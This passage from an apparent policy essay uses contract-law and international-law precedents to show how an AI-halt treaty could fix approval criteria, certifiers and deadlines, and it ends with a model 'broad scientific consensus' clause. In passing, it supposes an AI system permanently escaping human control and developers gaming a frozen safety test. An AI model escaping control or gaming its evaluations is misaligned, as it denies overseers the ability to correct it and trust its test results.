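The duty of good faith is much weaker against a strict reading that somebody sincerely holds. Contract law requires honest belief as a minimum and also applies objective tests, as Eisenberg (2018) explains in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*. But Feinman reports in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* that scholars have called the duty "a (nearly) empty vessel" and "an underenforced legal norm".

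### When one side has to be satisfied

Contract law has more definite rules for a party that must pay only if it is satisfied. These rules are national law and would not automatically govern a treaty, although the ICJ can apply principles that the main legal systems share. The contract rules are also useful models for drafters.

In *Morin Bldg. Products Co., Inc. v. Baystone Const., Inc* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, an American appeals court, considered a dispute over the aluminium walls of a Chevrolet plant in Indiana. The contract made the work subject to the final approval of General Motors' representative. He rejected the walls because the finish did not look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, even though the trade defines that type of finish as non-uniform and the building was a factory. The subcontractor sued for the unpaid $23,000 and won.

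Most American courts ask whether a reasonable person in the buyer's position would be satisfied, when that is practicable to judge. The Seventh Circuit explained that this test approximates what the parties would have written if they had foreseen the dispute. When there is no objective standard for the work, as with a portrait, the buyer can reject it if honestly dissatisfied.

The rule therefore helps applicants least when a condition is vague, which is when they most need help. A court might apply the objective test to "acceptable tracking and monitoring measures", because engineers could say whether a reasonable inspector would accept a system for counting chips. It is much less clear what a reasonable person would require before agreeing that AI is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", so an incumbent would probably need only an honest doubt to withhold agreement.

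A treaty can avoid the problem by specifying the standard for approval, for example by requiring the certifier to approve whatever a competent inspector would consider adequate given the same evidence. The certifier would then have to justify a refusal from the evidence and could not rely on its own unease.

### When one side prevents the test

An incumbent can also block an applicant from meeting a condition. In the American case Haymore v. Levinson, a builder was due money once his work on a house was satisfactory. The buyers produced a second list of repairs and then ordered him off the property before he could finish them. According to LexPlug's *Haymore v. Levinson*, the court held that his work was good enough by an objective standard, and that the buyers could not benefit from a failure they had caused.

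The classic British case concerned a steam-powered digging machine. Candey's *No Doctrine of Deemed Fulfilment in English Law* describes the contract, under which the buyer would pay if the machine dug 350 cubic yards of clay a day in a test on a properly prepared face. The buyer did not provide a proper test, and in 1881 the House of Lords made him pay. Lord Watson, one of the judges, reasoned that the law should treat the condition as met.

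The UK Supreme Court has rejected that reasoning for English law. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *King Crude Carriers SA and Others v Ridgebury November LLC and Others* dates the ruling to 12 November 2025 and lists prices totalling $49.4 million for the three tankers involved. The buyers owed a 10% deposit once a third party had opened an account for it, but they failed to supply the necessary documents, so the account was never opened. The sellers claimed the deposits, about $4.9 million, as a debt. The judges held unanimously that the condition had not been met, whoever was to blame, and that the sellers could seek only damages.

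Damages are worth less because the sellers must show what they lost, and the buyers argued that the sales would have fallen through anyway. An incumbent that refused to send inspectors to a data centre could similarly claim that the applicant's model would have failed the inspection.

Other systems are stricter with the party that obstructs. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, a party that breaches good faith by preventing a condition from being met "may not rely on the non-fulfilment of the condition", according to UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*.

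For a safety condition, a treaty should name a substitute tester in advance, who takes over if a party blocks the first one, rather than treat the test as passed or award damages. Treating an untested AI system as having passed could be catastrophic, whereas with a digging machine the buyer can lose some money. Damages don't give the applicant the permission it wanted.

### Fixing the criteria and the certifier

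Drafters can write the criteria into the treaty at signature and declare the list complete. The 1948 opinion shows that judges will enforce such a list against openly added conditions. A complete list does little to prevent vague terms from being reinterpreted, so the treaty should also include the tests, the pass marks and worked examples of borderline cases. Committing to criteria early also reduced favouritism in the hiring experiments.

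One remedy for vague terms is to have an independent certifier, who has no stake in the outcome, apply them. Builders have long relied on this. Chest of Books' *Satisfaction of Party Or Third Person As Condition*, an old treatise, explains that many contracts make payment depend on a certificate from an architect or engineer, and that courts generally uphold such terms if the certifier acts in good faith.

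But certification limits goalpost-shifting only if it obliges the authorities to lift the restriction. Kosovo waited years for visa-free travel after the European Commission had confirmed that it met every requirement. Appointment and funding also matter, because an architect chosen and paid by the owner has reason to please the owner. A certifier for AI would be more independent with a fixed budget, a single long term and appointing bodies from countries that have no system awaiting approval. Qualified people without a stake in the outcome may be hard to find, since most of the experts live in the countries with the most at stake.

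### Relief unless somebody objects

Suppose a council of fifteen votes on whether to confirm a certifier's approval. Seven members are in favour, four are against and four abstain. Relief fails if it needs eight votes, but succeeds if it follows automatically unless eight members object. Under the second rule, members who prefer delay but don't want to be seen voting for it can't block relief by abstaining.

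The WTO made a stronger version of this change in 1995. Under its predecessor, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling by withholding its consent. Now members adopt a ruling unless every member present agrees to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to agree. This made adoption almost automatic, but appointments to the WTO's appeals body still needed everyone's consent. The United States blocked them, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case. A losing government could then stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. An automatic step can therefore fail if one party can block appointments to a body it depends on.

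The Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme set defaults for both ending and restoring sanctions. The remaining UN restrictions were due to end in October 2025 without another vote. Until then, if a participant in the nuclear deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, three weeks before the restrictions were due to end. Russia and China disputed the three countries' right to use the procedure.

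The obvious danger of approval by default is that an AI system is released because nobody acted in time. The If Anyone Builds It draft counts the agency's silence as approval of a training run, but the agency can extend the deadline, which removes most of the protection for applicants. It would be better to require a positive finding from the technical certifier and apply the default only to the governments' confirmation of it. Governments could then no longer block the finding by failing to respond, and a missed deadline could never replace the safety assessment.

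### Controlling later changes

A treaty can require that any change to the criteria after an applicant has applied have that applicant's consent. This removes the threat of hold-up, but it also gives a veto to an applicant that is gaming the test, as the naval treaties gave one to Japan. Under a less rigid rule, each applicant is judged by the criteria in force when it applied, and changes apply only to later applicants.

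Drafters can also make every change apply to incumbents too. A council would think harder about its reasons for raising a pass mark from 95% to 99% if it then had to withdraw its own members' systems that scored 97%. A rule that applies to everyone can still burden some more than others. The whaling ban placed no burden on members without fleets, and a training limit that exempts existing models would fall mainly on newcomers.

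Written reasons give a court or the public something to examine. Macedonia won its case against Greece because Greece had put its reason on paper. Since governments may learn to say less, a treaty should make an objection valid only if it comes with written reasons limited to the listed criteria. A government could still invent a respectable-sounding reason, but it would then have to apply that reason consistently in later cases.

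A deadline needs a stated consequence for missing it, which the whaling commission's 1990 deadline lacked. Automatic approval protects applicants but may reward a developer for submitting a huge and confusing file. Transferring the decision to a substitute certifier leaves both sides with less to gain from wasting time.

Compensation could make delay expensive. In an earlier example, a year's delay was worth 3 to an incumbent. If arbitrators would recognise an unjustified delay only half the time, the payment would have to exceed 6 to deter it. A rich government might still pay that to hold back a military rival. The threat of having to pay could also frighten an honest certifier into approving something it doubted. The governments that object, rather than the certifier, should therefore pay, and only when arbitrators find that an objection had nothing to do with the criteria.

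### The argument over freezing the test

Freezing the criteria lets an applicant plan how to meet them. The public also benefits, because the threat of hold-up can otherwise deter applicants from starting safety work.

The 1948 dissenters argued that drafters can't foresee the future, and their argument is stronger for AI than it was for the UN. The kinds of state that might apply for UN membership changed over years or decades, whereas a test of AI models can become useless in less than a year, as some of Anthropic's did. A frozen test may also be flawed from the start, and developers will have a strong incentive to find the flaws.

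Whether to freeze the test or let a council revise it depends heavily on how bad a dangerous release is compared with an unjustified delay. Suppose a council would misuse the power to revise in 40% of cases, causing an unjustified delay each time, while a frozen test would let through a dangerous system in 5% of cases. Freezing then does less harm only if a dangerous release is less than eight times as bad as an unjustified delay. Anyone who thinks such a release could cause human extinction will put the ratio far higher and will want to keep the power to revise, even if governments abuse it often.

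That calculation leaves out the applicants who never start because they expect abuse. It also assumes that the test must be either entirely fixed or entirely open to change. A treaty can fix the purpose, the acceptable level of risk and the choice of certifier while allowing the certifier to replace worn-out questions with new ones of equal difficulty. In the 1955 debate, Peru's representative suggested that any reasonable doubt about an applicant should count in its favour. That is sensible for UN membership, but doubt about safety is the reason for restricting dangerous technology. A treaty could therefore apply Peru's rule to doubts about what the text means but not to doubts about whether the system is safe.

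### Emergency changes that expire

A compromise is to allow immediate changes when somebody finds a serious flaw, but have them expire after a fixed time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does this with thirty-day emergency orders, but it doesn't limit the number of consecutive orders.

Without a cap on renewals, repeated orders amount to a permanent change. Six consecutive 180-day orders would delay an applicant by almost three years. Requiring a fresh vote for each renewal helps only if the incumbents can't win that vote alone. It would be safer to allow only one renewal and have the independent certifier decide on it, based on published evidence.

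Expiry is hardest to handle when a real flaw is still unfixed as the time runs out. Returning to the old test would force the certifier to approve a system it had good reason to think dangerous, but continuing the emergency would mean the expiry date had little effect. One way out is to send the evidence to whoever made the original judgement and ask them to decide again, taking the flaw into account. The incumbents' power to delay would still end on schedule, and the evidence would still be considered.

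### Redrafting "broad scientific consensus"

The petition's first condition is a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". The clause below illustrates how a treaty could apply this condition. It releases one system at a time, since researchers may never agree about all possible systems. It does not cover the petition's other condition, public buy-in. Its numbers are arbitrary, but it states them explicitly.

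1. Broad scientific consensus exists when at least 225 of 300 researchers answer yes to the question in paragraph 2, in each of two surveys six months apart. No party may demand further proof of consensus.
2. The question is: "If this applicant develops this system as it is likely to in practice, under the safety rules in Annex A, is there less than a 1% chance that the system will cause a million deaths or permanently escape human control?"
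3. A Panel draws the researchers by lot from everyone with at least three peer-reviewed papers on machine learning or AI safety in the past five years. At most 60 may work for AI developers.
4. Nine national academies of science, none from a state with a seat on the Council, each appoint one Panel member for a single seven-year term.
5. The Panel begins the first survey within 90 days of an application. If it fails to, or a party obstructs it, the substitute body named in Annex B runs the surveys.
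6. The prohibition on the system ends 60 days after the second survey unless a majority of all parties object. Each objecting party must publish relevant evidence that the researchers did not have. An objection lapses after one year, and parties may not repeat it on the same evidence.
7. Amendments to this clause or Annex A apply only to later applicants, unless an earlier applicant consents. They apply equally to systems that the parties already operate.
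8. Six Panel members may suspend a result for 180 days, and renew the suspension once, if they publish evidence of a serious flaw in the survey or Annex A. The Panel then gives the evidence to a new sample of researchers and repeats both surveys.
9. If arbitrators find that an objection had no connection with the question in paragraph 2, the objecting parties pay the applicant's costs from the delay.

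The question is about likely practice because the petition's wording is "will", which is stricter than "can". The second survey makes it harder to pass by luck. If only 72% of eligible researchers really agreed, an applicant would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing a single survey and a roughly even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Requiring two passes in a row cuts the chance to about 2% for each pair of surveys.

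Somebody must still decide which journals count as peer-reviewed and which papers are about AI safety, and those decisions can settle the outcome. Suppose 85% of machine-learning researchers would answer yes but only 60% of safety specialists. The overall yes share reaches 75% only if machine-learning researchers make up at least 60% of the sample. An incumbent could tip the result without changing the number 225 by persuading the Panel to recognise a few more safety journals, and a developer could tip it the other way by persuading the Panel to recognise fewer.

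The researchers also have to interpret "escape human control", and may apply a stricter standard as the obvious dangers become rarer, as the students did with blue dots. Some may answer strategically because they want the halt to end or to continue. Annex A is also a large gap, since whoever writes the safety rules decides what the researchers are judging. Even an honest consensus can be wrong, so a government might reasonably want the system to pass technical tests as well, which it would have to list when it signs.

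Paragraph 6 still lets a majority of governments postpone a release for a year at a time, provided they find new evidence each time. Removing that power would protect applicants better, but few governments would sign a treaty that left them unable to act on something the researchers had missed.

No clause can force a powerful state to accept the result. But because the prohibition would end without a further vote, the applicant would not need another decision from its rivals, whereas Macedonia needed one from NATO. A state that then attacked the applicant's data centre could no longer claim to be enforcing the treaty. It might attack anyway, leaving the applicant with a claim for damages or a judgment like the one Macedonia won in 2011.
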